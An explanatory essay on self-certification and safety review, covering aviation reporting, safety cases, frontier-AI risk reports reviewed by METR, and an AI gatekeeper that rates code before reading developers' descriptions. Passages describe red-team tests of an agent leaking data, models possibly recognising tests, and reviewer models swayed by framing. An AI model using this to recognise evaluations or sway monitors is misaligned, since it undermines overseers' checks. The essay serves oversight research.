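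NASA removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the pilot as a time-stamped receipt. The FAA may not use the report for enforcement unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can show the receipt to avoid the penalty.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and now generally receives over 10,000 a month. People would probably not have kept reporting for 50 years if their reports had often been used against them. These numbers don't prove that the system has made flying safer, though, and NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

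A company could copy the separation of roles by setting up an anonymous channel, which should be run by a group with no say over penalties or bonuses. Reviewers can't correct a product's rating if they don't know which product a report is about, so the channel would be more useful for general lessons, such as that developers misunderstand the question about location data when a shared library collects the data.

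### Correcting a risk rating after submission

No one appears to have tested leniency on developers who report to an AI gatekeeper, so we can only infer its value there. In the earlier example, a false low rating saved a team 10 days. If an audit exposed the misreport, the team lost those 10 days and another 30. Under a simple rule based on the EPA's two-part penalty, a team that corrects its own rating would go to full review, which takes back the 10 days, but it wouldn't lose the other 30.

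| Audit rate, if audits find 80% of misreports | Expected cost of staying silent | Cost of correcting the rating | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4 days | 10 days | Stay silent |
| 31% | 10 days | 10 days | About equal |
| 40% | 12.8 days | 10 days | Correct it |

Correcting a misreport breaks even with staying silent when 31% of low ratings are audited, the same rate that deters misreports in the first place. Leniency therefore can't replace audits. This fits Short's finding, reported in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, that regulators get firms to keep their promises more by watching them than by warning them. A company that can audit only 20% of low ratings could instead raise the extra penalty from 30 days to 60. Developers who stayed silent would then lose 11.2 days on average, so correcting would again be the better choice.

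If the audit rate is already high enough to deter misreports, most corrections will come from teams that made an honest mistake or whose product has changed. Suppose a developer reports that her product doesn't request users' location, then learns three weeks later that a shared library does. Her answer was an error, but it becomes a misreport if she knowingly leaves it in place. Without leniency for correcting it, she might face the same penalty as someone who had lied from the start, so she would have little reason to come forward.

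Correcting a form may have worse consequences for a team than the policy states. If the feature is already live, withdrawing it for review could upset users and embarrass the team. The company could instead switch off only the undeclared location access and leave the rest running. It should be more careful about leaving the whole feature on during the review, because teams could then launch first, correct the form later and keep the time they had saved. An exception might be reasonable when records show that the team could not have known about the access, for example because the library changed after submission.

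Correcting a report should take minutes. The developer could change one answer, add a sentence of explanation and receive a time-stamped receipt. The reduction in penalty should end once the team learns that an audit or an incident has put its product under scrutiny. Kaplow and Shavell similarly argue that a suspect who confesses after the police have gathered strong evidence should get a smaller reduction. The EPA had trouble with its 10-day limit, which suggests giving developers a reasonable time to correct a wrong answer after they discover it, though changing an answer on a form should take less time than investigating a factory.

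Managers can cancel out this leniency even if the policy stays the same. At a company that judges teams partly on how quickly they launch, a correction that causes a 10-day delay may also hurt someone's performance review. The company could leave the delay out of that review the first time. A team that keeps correcting its ratings after launch should lose the leniency, as a repeat offender does under the EPA's rules.

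## What do safety cases show about arguments written by the applicant?

A product can be dangerous even when every answer on its application form is accurate, so many industries ask the applicant for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. International standards recommend safety cases for cars, railway electronics and radioactive waste, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). A safety case demands much more than a questionnaire, but it is still a form of self-certification, because the applicant usually writes it or pays someone to write it.

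### Claim, context, argument, evidence

Suppose the feature that suggests nearby friends reads each user's exact location, lists the nearest people first, and stores only the city. A small safety case for it might look like this.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the team wants the reviewer to accept | Nobody can use the feature to find out where another user lives |
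| Context | The conditions under which the claim should hold | Adults who have opted in, using the current version |
| Argument | Why the evidence supports the claim | An attacker could learn an address only from what the feature displays or stores, and both contain only the city |
| Evidence | Facts that someone can check | Screenshots, storage records, and a test in which ten people spent an hour trying to find a volunteer's home and failed |

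On a questionnaire, the team would say that the feature uses location data, stores only the city and deletes it after a day. The safety case also has to explain why this protects anyone, which a reviewer can challenge. Here all the evidence is accurate, but the argument fails because the order of the list reveals more than the list itself. The reviewer might notice that a stalker could walk around the city, watch a name move up and down the list, and work out the person's street.

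The applicant can also mislead through its choice of claim and context. This case leaves out teenagers who lie about their age. A narrower claim, such as "nobody outside the company can read the stored data", might be true but not cover the risk from stalkers. A reviewer should probably ask whether the claim covers the harm that matters before looking at the evidence.

### The Nimrod

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft flown by Britain's Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2009), the barrister commissioned by the government to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* that the accident was avoidable and that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent it.

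The Nimrod fire probably started when fuel touched a hot pipe. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 were all crucial, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, and earlier incidents should have been a warning. A safety case is supposed to find dangers like this. The Nimrod's took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, and was finished in March 2005, about 18 months before the fire.

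The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, without making this clear to the ministry.

The review's main explanation is that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case then became a paperwork exercise, according to the extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Because they already believed the aircraft was safe, they had little reason to look for evidence that it wasn't.

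Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A fault that destroys one aircraft every 50 years on average has a 55% chance of destroying none in 30 years. The design also changed during that time, so only the years after 1989 tested the aircraft with all three flaws. A software team that cites a product's long record without an incident has the same problem if the product has changed over that period.

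The ministry accepted the work with little review or challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. QinetiQ supported the safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports. Each organisation could therefore be reassured by the others' involvement, although none had checked the argument properly.

Even so, Haddon-Cave did not recommend abolishing safety cases. The review proposed renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the organisation that runs the system write them itself. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the review's reasoning that they "are about managing risk, not assuming safety".

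### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem goes deeper than one badly run project. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she argues that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers can nearly always find some such evidence. In the example, the ten testers failed to find the volunteer's home. A team trying to prove the system safe would record that result and stop, whereas a team trying to prove it dangerous would ask what the testers had not tried.

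Leveson would start from the harm instead. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the losses they want to prevent, such as a stalker finding a victim's home, and work backwards to the ways each could happen. They succeed when they find a problem, so they look for ways the system could cause harm.

The bias may also affect the regulator. A reviewer who reads 200 pages arguing that a system is safe follows the applicant's reasoning about the evidence and may never think of a danger the applicant left out. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher, attributed this view to Leveson in a 2014 mailing-list debate. Ladkin (2014), in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, replied by asking why the engineers who approve US civil aircraft designs did not suffer from the same bias "in spades". Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, pointed out that some companies submit the same material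 for the same equipment in both civil aviation and safety-case proceedings, and reported seeing no systematic bias in how assessors handled it.

Ladkin's question looks less rhetorical since the 737 MAX, where Boeing's own description helped keep regulators from looking closely at dangerous software. But the case also supports part of the reply, because American aircraft certification did not rest on a single safety case. The bias seems to come from letting the applicant choose what the reviewer sees, whatever the format. A questionnaire written by the regulator reduces the problem somewhat, because the applicant doesn't choose the questions.

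Some supporters of safety cases take the criticism seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research has shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias.

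### Putting the doubts on record

One remedy is an independent assessor with the time and the duty to examine the evidence. QinetiQ, the independent assessor for the Nimrod, did not read the reports. The assessor also should not depend on the applicant for its next contract, which was a problem with auditors in Gujarat.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose another remedy in Assurance 2.0, their method for building safety cases, which is to make counterarguments part of the case. They call a recorded reason for doubt a "defeater". It may challenge a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from evidence to claim. Whoever writes the case has to answer each defeater by showing that it is wrong, fixing the system or the argument, or accepting it as a residual doubt and explaining why the remaining risk is tolerable.

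In the example, the defeater might be "The order of the list reveals distance." The team could test this by having someone walk around the city with the app open. If the attack worked, the team could list people in random order and repeat the test. If the attack still worked one time in a thousand, the team could accept that risk, but the reviewer would know it had done so.

An auditor could also compare a record of doubts with the team's design notes. This use is an inference, since Bloomfield and Rushby mainly discuss whether confidence in a system is justified.

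Teams might record only the doubts they can easily answer, much as companies admit to missing paperwork more readily than to serious emissions, so someone who gains nothing from the launch should add some of the defeaters. That person could also carry out the kind of hazard analysis Leveson recommends, and the team could then organise its safety case around the results. Hazard analysis and safety cases are compatible, provided the search for hazards comes first and the people doing it are free to find them.

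### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is very little controlled evidence on whether safety cases improve safety. Industries tend to adopt safety cases after a disaster and along with other reforms, so a later fall in accidents doesn't show which reform worked. Serious accidents are also too rare for most companies to learn much from their own record. The Nimrod safety case is a single example, chosen because it failed, and safety cases that prevent accidents don't lead to public inquiries.

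Habli and colleagues reply that we could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth its cost, and that for most activities nobody has answered the question. This is a fair objection to singling out safety cases, but it doesn't give us a reason to trust them.

The evidence for methods of quantifying confidence is no better. If a claim requires three independent things to be true and the team is 90% sure of each, the team should be only 73% sure of the claim (0.9³), but the 90% is the team's own judgement. More elaborate calculations have been proposed, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found that researchers usually don't test these methods in controlled experiments or against historical data. They tend to give one example in which the answer looks plausible.

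A useful experiment on software review would be fairly cheap. A company could plant known faults in 100 old changes and count how many faults three groups of reviewers find. One group would get the code and a questionnaire about each change, another the code and a safety case, and the third the code alone. If the group with the code alone found the most faults, that would suggest the applicant's argument was leading reviewers away from them.

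### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, have begun to write safety cases or documents like them. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, that it can be trusted not to try, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

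Tomek Korbak and colleagues worked out an example of the second kind in 2025, for a company's internal AI agent that might leak sensitive data. A red team, whose job is to attack the safeguards, builds a model that tries to leak data in a realistic test environment. The developer then has to defend the claims that the red team drew out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk errs on the side of caution. This approach answers some of Leveson's criticism because the evidence comes from people trying to cause the harm, though the developer still judges whether they tried hard enough.

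OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its early requirements cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model pursued something its developer did not intend. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Including incidents is a good sign, since a developer that has to explain its failures can't rely only on tests that went well.

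In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how safety cases fit into the company's wider process. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release, and requires a review before the model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the company keeps the model in a contained environment. Before and during staff use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behavior. At public release, it adds protection against misuse by outsiders. Unlike the Nimrod's long-delayed safety case, a staged review lets the company revise its argument as the model gains access to more people and systems.

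But OpenAI still writes these arguments and is their main judge. It has started to bring in outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names four organisations that will examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols rightly cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, but it is too early to know what the assessors will be able to publish if they find something embarrassing.

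### How Anthropic argues that its models are safe

Anthropic has been publishing this kind of argument for longer. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an external review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

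By August 2026 the reports had become much longer. In its section on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends eight numbered claims, two of which have sub-claims. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

That limitation matters because of how the argument combines its evidence. For example, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It supports this with four sub-claims, based on its earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the training processes it used, and its alignment tests. Each sub-claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

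Four modest pieces of evidence can together justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models are dangerous, every safe model looks fine on all four, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance of looking fine on each. If the four are independent, a dangerous model passes all of them only 0.8% of the time, and a model that passes them all has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If they share a blind spot, so that any model that passes one passes all four, that chance is about 3%, or 36 times as high. It would therefore be more useful for a reviewer to find out whether the same mistake could affect all four pieces of evidence than to strengthen any one of them.

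### When METR checked the argument

Anthropic's reports also cover the risk that AI will automate much of AI research, which could make progress too fast for safety measures to keep up. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the February 2026 report. It agreed that the risk from the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. METR could find these flaws because Anthropic had set out its argument. If Anthropic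 had only entered a rating of "very low" on a form, the rating would have been right, but nobody would have learned that the reasons for it were poor.

The disagreement in the review of the August report was more serious. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A twofold difference in the estimated rate of progress can therefore determine whether the threshold is met.

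In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company expressed more doubt in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

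METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public statement was accurate about Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to the threshold or how uncertain the company was. The published texts do not show why the two versions differed.

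METR could see this because it had access to far more than the public report. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic, who held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). They did not ask to use those models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

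Reviewers' access can vary a lot. For an earlier METR review of a different section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. A reviewer with that access can test whether an argument is coherent but has to take most of the underlying data on trust.

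As of October, METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The reviewers said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On a composite of many benchmarks, they measured 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is too wide to say with much confidence whether the true figure is above or below two.

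Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, though they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. It includes a table of which important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a real concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. Still, Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers must therefore trust the assessor instead of the applicant, which is an improvement only as long as the assessor is independent. METR has no fee to lose, but it does need Anthropic's permission to conduct another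 assessment.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thought the company had already met it.

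## How should an AI gatekeeper read a developer's description?

METR could question Anthropic's wording because it had seen the evidence behind it. An AI gatekeeper can do the same if it reads the code as well as the developer's description, but reading the two together can weaken its judgement. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which tested older models, found that language models reviewing code miss more faults when the accompanying text presents a change as safe, and that hiding the text reverses most of this effect.

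More recent models show a related weakness. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models the same code with different information about its author, the reviewer's task or the result of an earlier check. All eight changed some of their verdicts. The framing of the task had the largest effect. In C and C++ code, it changed GPT 5.2's detection rate for vulnerable samples by 11 to 21 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14 to 17 points. Information about the author changed each model's rate by less than 5 points. But Claude changed more verdicts than its small overall shift suggests. In one comparison, 12 verdicts moved in one direction and 15 in the other.

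The added information changed how often the models flagged samples but did not make them better at finding faults. When they flagged more of the vulnerable samples, they also flagged more of the harmless ones, by about the same margin. In the tests that varied the author, about half of the flagged samples were vulnerable. Flagging at random would have done about as well, since half of all the samples were vulnerable. The added information might have less effect on a model that could tell the samples apart, and newer models have since replaced both GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

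Other results are more reassuring. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) reports that Thornton tested eight models and found that comments arguing that code was safe had no significant overall effect on detection. Better instructions may also help. The prompting method in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) made models about 51% less sensitive to biased wording in software decisions. About half of that sensitivity remained, whereas withholding a developer's description from the model would prevent the description from influencing it at all.

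Hiding the developer's description does not correct for how the gatekeeper's owner frames the task, so the owner should test any new instructions on code with known faults before using them.

### Rating the artefact first

A gatekeeper can rate the artefact before reading anything the developer wrote about it. No one appears to have tested the full procedure below on product reviews, so the case for it is an inference from the studies of code review.

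1. The company's software collects the code change, the permissions it needs, records of where its data goes, and logs of tests run on the company's own servers. A log that the developer supplies is closer to another description.
2. Fixed rules and a language model rate this material without seeing the questionnaire, the title of the change or the author's name.
3. The gatekeeper stores the artefact rating, so that a persuasive description cannot lower it afterwards.
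4. In a separate run, a model rates the description alone and lists the facts it states.
5. The gatekeeper compares the two ratings and the two sets of facts, and sends disagreements to full review.

Suppose the artefact for the friend-suggestion feature includes a permission to read location history and a data flow from the location service to the ranking system. The gatekeeper rates the artefact high-risk. The developer describes the feature as "a small improvement to friend suggestions", which on its own deserves a low-risk rating. The gatekeeper sends the change to full review and tells the reviewer that the description omits location history.

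| Artefact rating | Description rating | What the gatekeeper does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Gives a low rating, but keeps the change in the random draw for audits |
| High | High | Sends the change to full review |
| High | Low | Sends it to full review and lists what the description left out or contradicted |
| Low | High | Sends it to full review, because the developer may know of a risk that the code does not show |

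The gatekeeper has to compare the facts as well as the ratings, because the artefact and the description could both deserve a moderate rating for different reasons. For example, the code might read location history while the description mentions only a new payment option.

Some of the changes sent to full review would be false alarms. In the earlier example, 60% of misreports and 4% of honest submissions showed a mismatch. If 30 out of 1,000 low-risk descriptions were misreports, the gatekeeper would send about 57 changes to full review, including 18 misreports. Reviewers would probably accept a check that was right almost a third of the time. The other 12 misreports would get through, so the company would still need random audits.

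Anthropic uses a similar separation in Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier judges risky actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic says fixed rules allow most actions before they reach the classifier, including file reads and searches that cannot change anything. According to Backslash Security, a security company, the classifier sees the user's request and the agent's next action, but not the agent's reasoning. Otherwise, that reasoning might lead the classifier to approve something dangerous.

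Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers caught 13.6% of them, and auto mode caught 89%. This is good evidence that an automated gate can outperform people who approve one request after another, although the testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. The experiment does not show how much of auto mode's success comes from hiding the agent's reasoning from its classifier, because Anthropic compared the classifier with people and not with a classifier that could read that reasoning.

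Even with the form hidden, the gatekeeper still sees some of the developer's words in code comments and in the names of files and functions. OpenAI's Codex Security treats all such text as data and drops a suspected fault only if the source code itself gives a reason to, according to *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*. A gatekeeper could apply the same rule to comments. Permissions and data flows are safer still to rely on, because they do not depend on the names the developer chooses.

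### How well code predicts risk

Artefact-first rating is useful only if the artefact contains enough information to rate. The best-documented test of this is Meta's Diff Risk Score, the model in RADAR that predicts whether a code change will cause a serious incident. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested several versions on 181,052 changes, 305 of which had caused incidents. Meta investigates every serious incident and has experts identify the cause, so its labels for which changes caused incidents are better than those in most research on software faults.

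| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by holding back changes at random | Incidents caught by a simple statistical model | Incidents caught by a language model trained on past incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The statistical model uses facts such as how many files the change touches, whether those files have caused incidents before and how many changes the author has made. It uses nothing the author wrote about the change, yet at the 10% level it catches almost three times as many incidents as chance would. A team would struggle to change most of these facts by rewording a form.

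The language model does better, but it also reads the title of the change and the developer's test plan, so we cannot tell how much of its advantage comes from the code. A company that wanted an artefact-first score would have to retrain the model without that text and measure how much its performance dropped.

Most flagged changes are harmless, even with the better model. Of the roughly 18,100 changes held back when the threshold is set at 10% of the test, 129 caused incidents, or about one in 140. The scores are accurate enough to decide which changes to review more closely, but a high score is very weak evidence that any particular change is dangerous.

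Meta (2025) reports 19 uses for the score. During one sensitive period in 2024, the score let developers release more than 10,000 changes that an ordinary freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on production.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar approach at Amazon's Prime Video. The researchers trained a model on 2,980 changes, 149 of which had caused incidents. They left out developers' experience and record, partly to protect privacy. The model caught 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky. On changes from 14 open-source projects, it caught 88% of the risky ones, but only 69% of those it flagged were risky.

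Kurup and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the Prime Video changes directly, giving it the code, the description, the extracted measurements and some business context. It caught 78% of the risky changes, almost the same share as the trained model, but only 16% of the changes it flagged were risky. That works out to roughly 620 false alarms across 2,980 changes, compared with nine for the trained model.

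The description shouldn't be blamed for this gap, because the trained model had learned from most of Prime Video's past incidents, while Claude had seen at most six labelled examples. The Claude model was also an older one. Abreu and colleagues similarly found that language models not trained on past incidents caught fewer of them than the simple statistical model did. A company should probably train its gatekeeper's risk score on its own incidents before relying on a general model's impression.

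The Prime Video model made some use of the developer's words. One of its inputs was the type of change, which a language model inferred from the commit message, the note a developer attaches to a code change. Leaving out that input and a set of coding-style measures reduced the model's overall accuracy only slightly. The complexity of the code was far more informative than the number of lines changed. This is encouraging because splitting a large change into small ones reduces the number of lines in each but does not make the underlying files simpler.

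Both companies trained their models on reported incidents. If nobody notices that a feature reads too much data, the model learns to treat similar features as safe. Fixed rules that send any new use of location history to full review would partly correct for this.

### Why the highest score should count

The gatekeeper still has to rate the description, and two descriptions of the same facts can get different scores. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove that anyone who can choose between such descriptions can game the score. They had in mind a regulator auditing a recommender system, the software that chooses what a social media user sees next.

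Suppose a harmful video gets a score of 0.85 with one caption and 0.10 with another, and the two captions mean the same thing. A platform that shows only the first version gets an audit score of 0.85. If it switches to the second, its score falls to 0.10, although viewers see the same harmful video just as often. A platform can lower its score this way under any scoring system that gives different scores to two equivalent versions, however good the system is otherwise.

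Burnat and Davidson propose grouping equivalent versions and giving each one the highest score in its group, so that switching versions doesn't change the score. They also show that no rule that gives lower scores is equally cautious. The new score has to be the same for every version in a group, or developers could still lower it by switching. If it must also never be lower than any version's original score, it has to be at least as high as the highest original score in the group.

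Suppose three equivalent descriptions of the friend-suggestion feature score 0.10, 0.35 and 0.85, and the gatekeeper sends anything above 0.5 to full review.

| Scoring rule | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score only the version the team submits | 0.10, if the team picks the lowest | Low rating |
| Average the three | 0.43 | Low rating |
| Take the highest | 0.85 | Full review |

The average also stops the team from gaining by its choice of version, since all three now get 0.43. But it lets two mild descriptions outweigh the one that made the risk clear.

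In a synthetic test, Burnat and Davidson let a platform choose what to recommend as long as its average score stayed under a limit. With a limit of 0.20 and direct scoring, the platform could pass the audit while recommending only harmful items. Under the highest-score rule, harmful items made up 7.4% of its recommendations. Because the scores were invented, the size of this gap could change with different scores, though the proof would still hold.

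The paper is about audits of recommender systems, so applying its fix to developers' descriptions is an inference. A gatekeeper could ask a model to restate each description in a few plain ways, check that every version keeps the same facts, and score the original and all the restatements. It could do this whether a person or an AI tool wrote the description.

This protects against favourable wording but not against false statements. If a developer falsely writes that the feature uses no location data, every faithful restatement will repeat the falsehood, and even the highest score will be low. Burnat and Davidson's method has a similar limit. It can cap the share of recommendations that are harmful, but the cap depends on the scoring system giving at least one version of each harmful item a high score. If every version of one item scores 0.05 and the audit limit is 0.20, the cap is 400%,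 which is worthless. The gatekeeper therefore also needs the artefact rating.

### False alarms from the highest score

Using the highest of several scores makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a harmless description has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold. If the gatekeeper scores three versions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold is 14%. With ten versions, it is 40%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a model tends to make the same mistake about similar sentences. The company could reduce false alarms by using only a few versions and basing the threshold on the highest scores of past changes that proved harmless.

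Bad grouping causes more false alarms. Burnat and Davidson warn that a chain of small, plausible rewordings can connect two versions with different meanings. "Stores the user's city" might become "stores the user's area" and then "stores the user's location". A harmless feature would then get the score of a much riskier one. They recommend publishing the length of the longest chain in each group and the weakest link in it. A gatekeeper could more simply compare every restatement with the original description, so that no chain can form.

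### Changing the words or changing the risk

Teams will respond to any gatekeeper whose ratings affect them, however it scores their changes. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for sorting people or products into categories. The Contestant sees the rule and can alter its input, with some effort or expense, before the Jury applies it. The Jury wants to classify the original input correctly, while the Contestant wants the favourable category with as little effort or expense as possible. The paper connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it.

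What the Jury can do depends largely on how much work it takes to alter the input. In the running example, a low rating saves a team 10 working days, or about 80 hours. If an hour of rewording lowers a description's score by 0.1, it is worth any team's time to reword its description until it scores zero, and no threshold can separate safe changes from risky ones.

Suppose that lowering the artefact's score by 0.1 takes five days of work, even if the work makes the product no safer, and that no team would do the work to lower its score by more than 0.2. If changes with an original score below 0.5 are safe, the company could set the threshold at 0.3. Teams that start below 0.5 could get under it, but those that start above 0.5 would have to do more work than the low rating is worth.

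This sorts the changes correctly, but safe teams that start between 0.3 and 0.5 must do up to 10 days of pointless work or go through an unnecessary full review. In practice, the effort needed to change a rating is also much harder to estimate. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise treats the best overall rule as impractical to find. A company would do better to base its ratings on things that are hard to fake than to search for a perfect threshold.

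The model measures the Jury's accuracy against the original input, which makes sense if the Contestant has changed only the wording. But a team can also lower its risk rating by making the product safer, and then it deserves the lower rating.

The company can test whether its gatekeeper makes this distinction. It would first rewrite the descriptions of some old changes without touching the artefacts, which should not lower any risk rating. It would then make some of the artefacts safer without changing their descriptions, which should lower the ratings for those changes.

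A randomised trial at Meta shows why the difference can be hard to see. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,794 code changes that the Diff Risk Score had placed among the riskiest 5%. For about half of them, the company added a recommended reviewer and warned authors who tried to release the change without that reviewer's approval. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason.

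In that group, the share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher, in relative terms, than in the other group. Authors also abandoned 13% more of their changes, and reviewers wrote more comments. The extra process lengthened the time to release by only 0.45%.

Paraspatki and colleagues take the lower scores as confirmation that code authors and reviewers reduced the risk. They may well be right, since people revised their code more often and discussed it more. But the evidence for lower risk is the same score that the code authors were trying to lower, and the trial did not measure whether the changes caused fewer incidents. The version of the score described by Abreu and colleagues is also based on the title and test plan, so new wording could account for some of the fall. Meta could check this by rescoring the final code with the original title and test plan.

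### What only the description can supply

The description may be the only source for a feature's purpose or expected reach, so a gatekeeper that ignored it would miss some risks.

Descriptions also help reviewers understand the code. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, studied 80,000 proposed changes in 156 software projects and surveyed 64 developers. Those surveyed valued explanations of a change's purpose and code because these preserve the reasons for the change. Developers were more likely to write a description when the change was complex, which suggests they write one when it is useful and not only as a formality.

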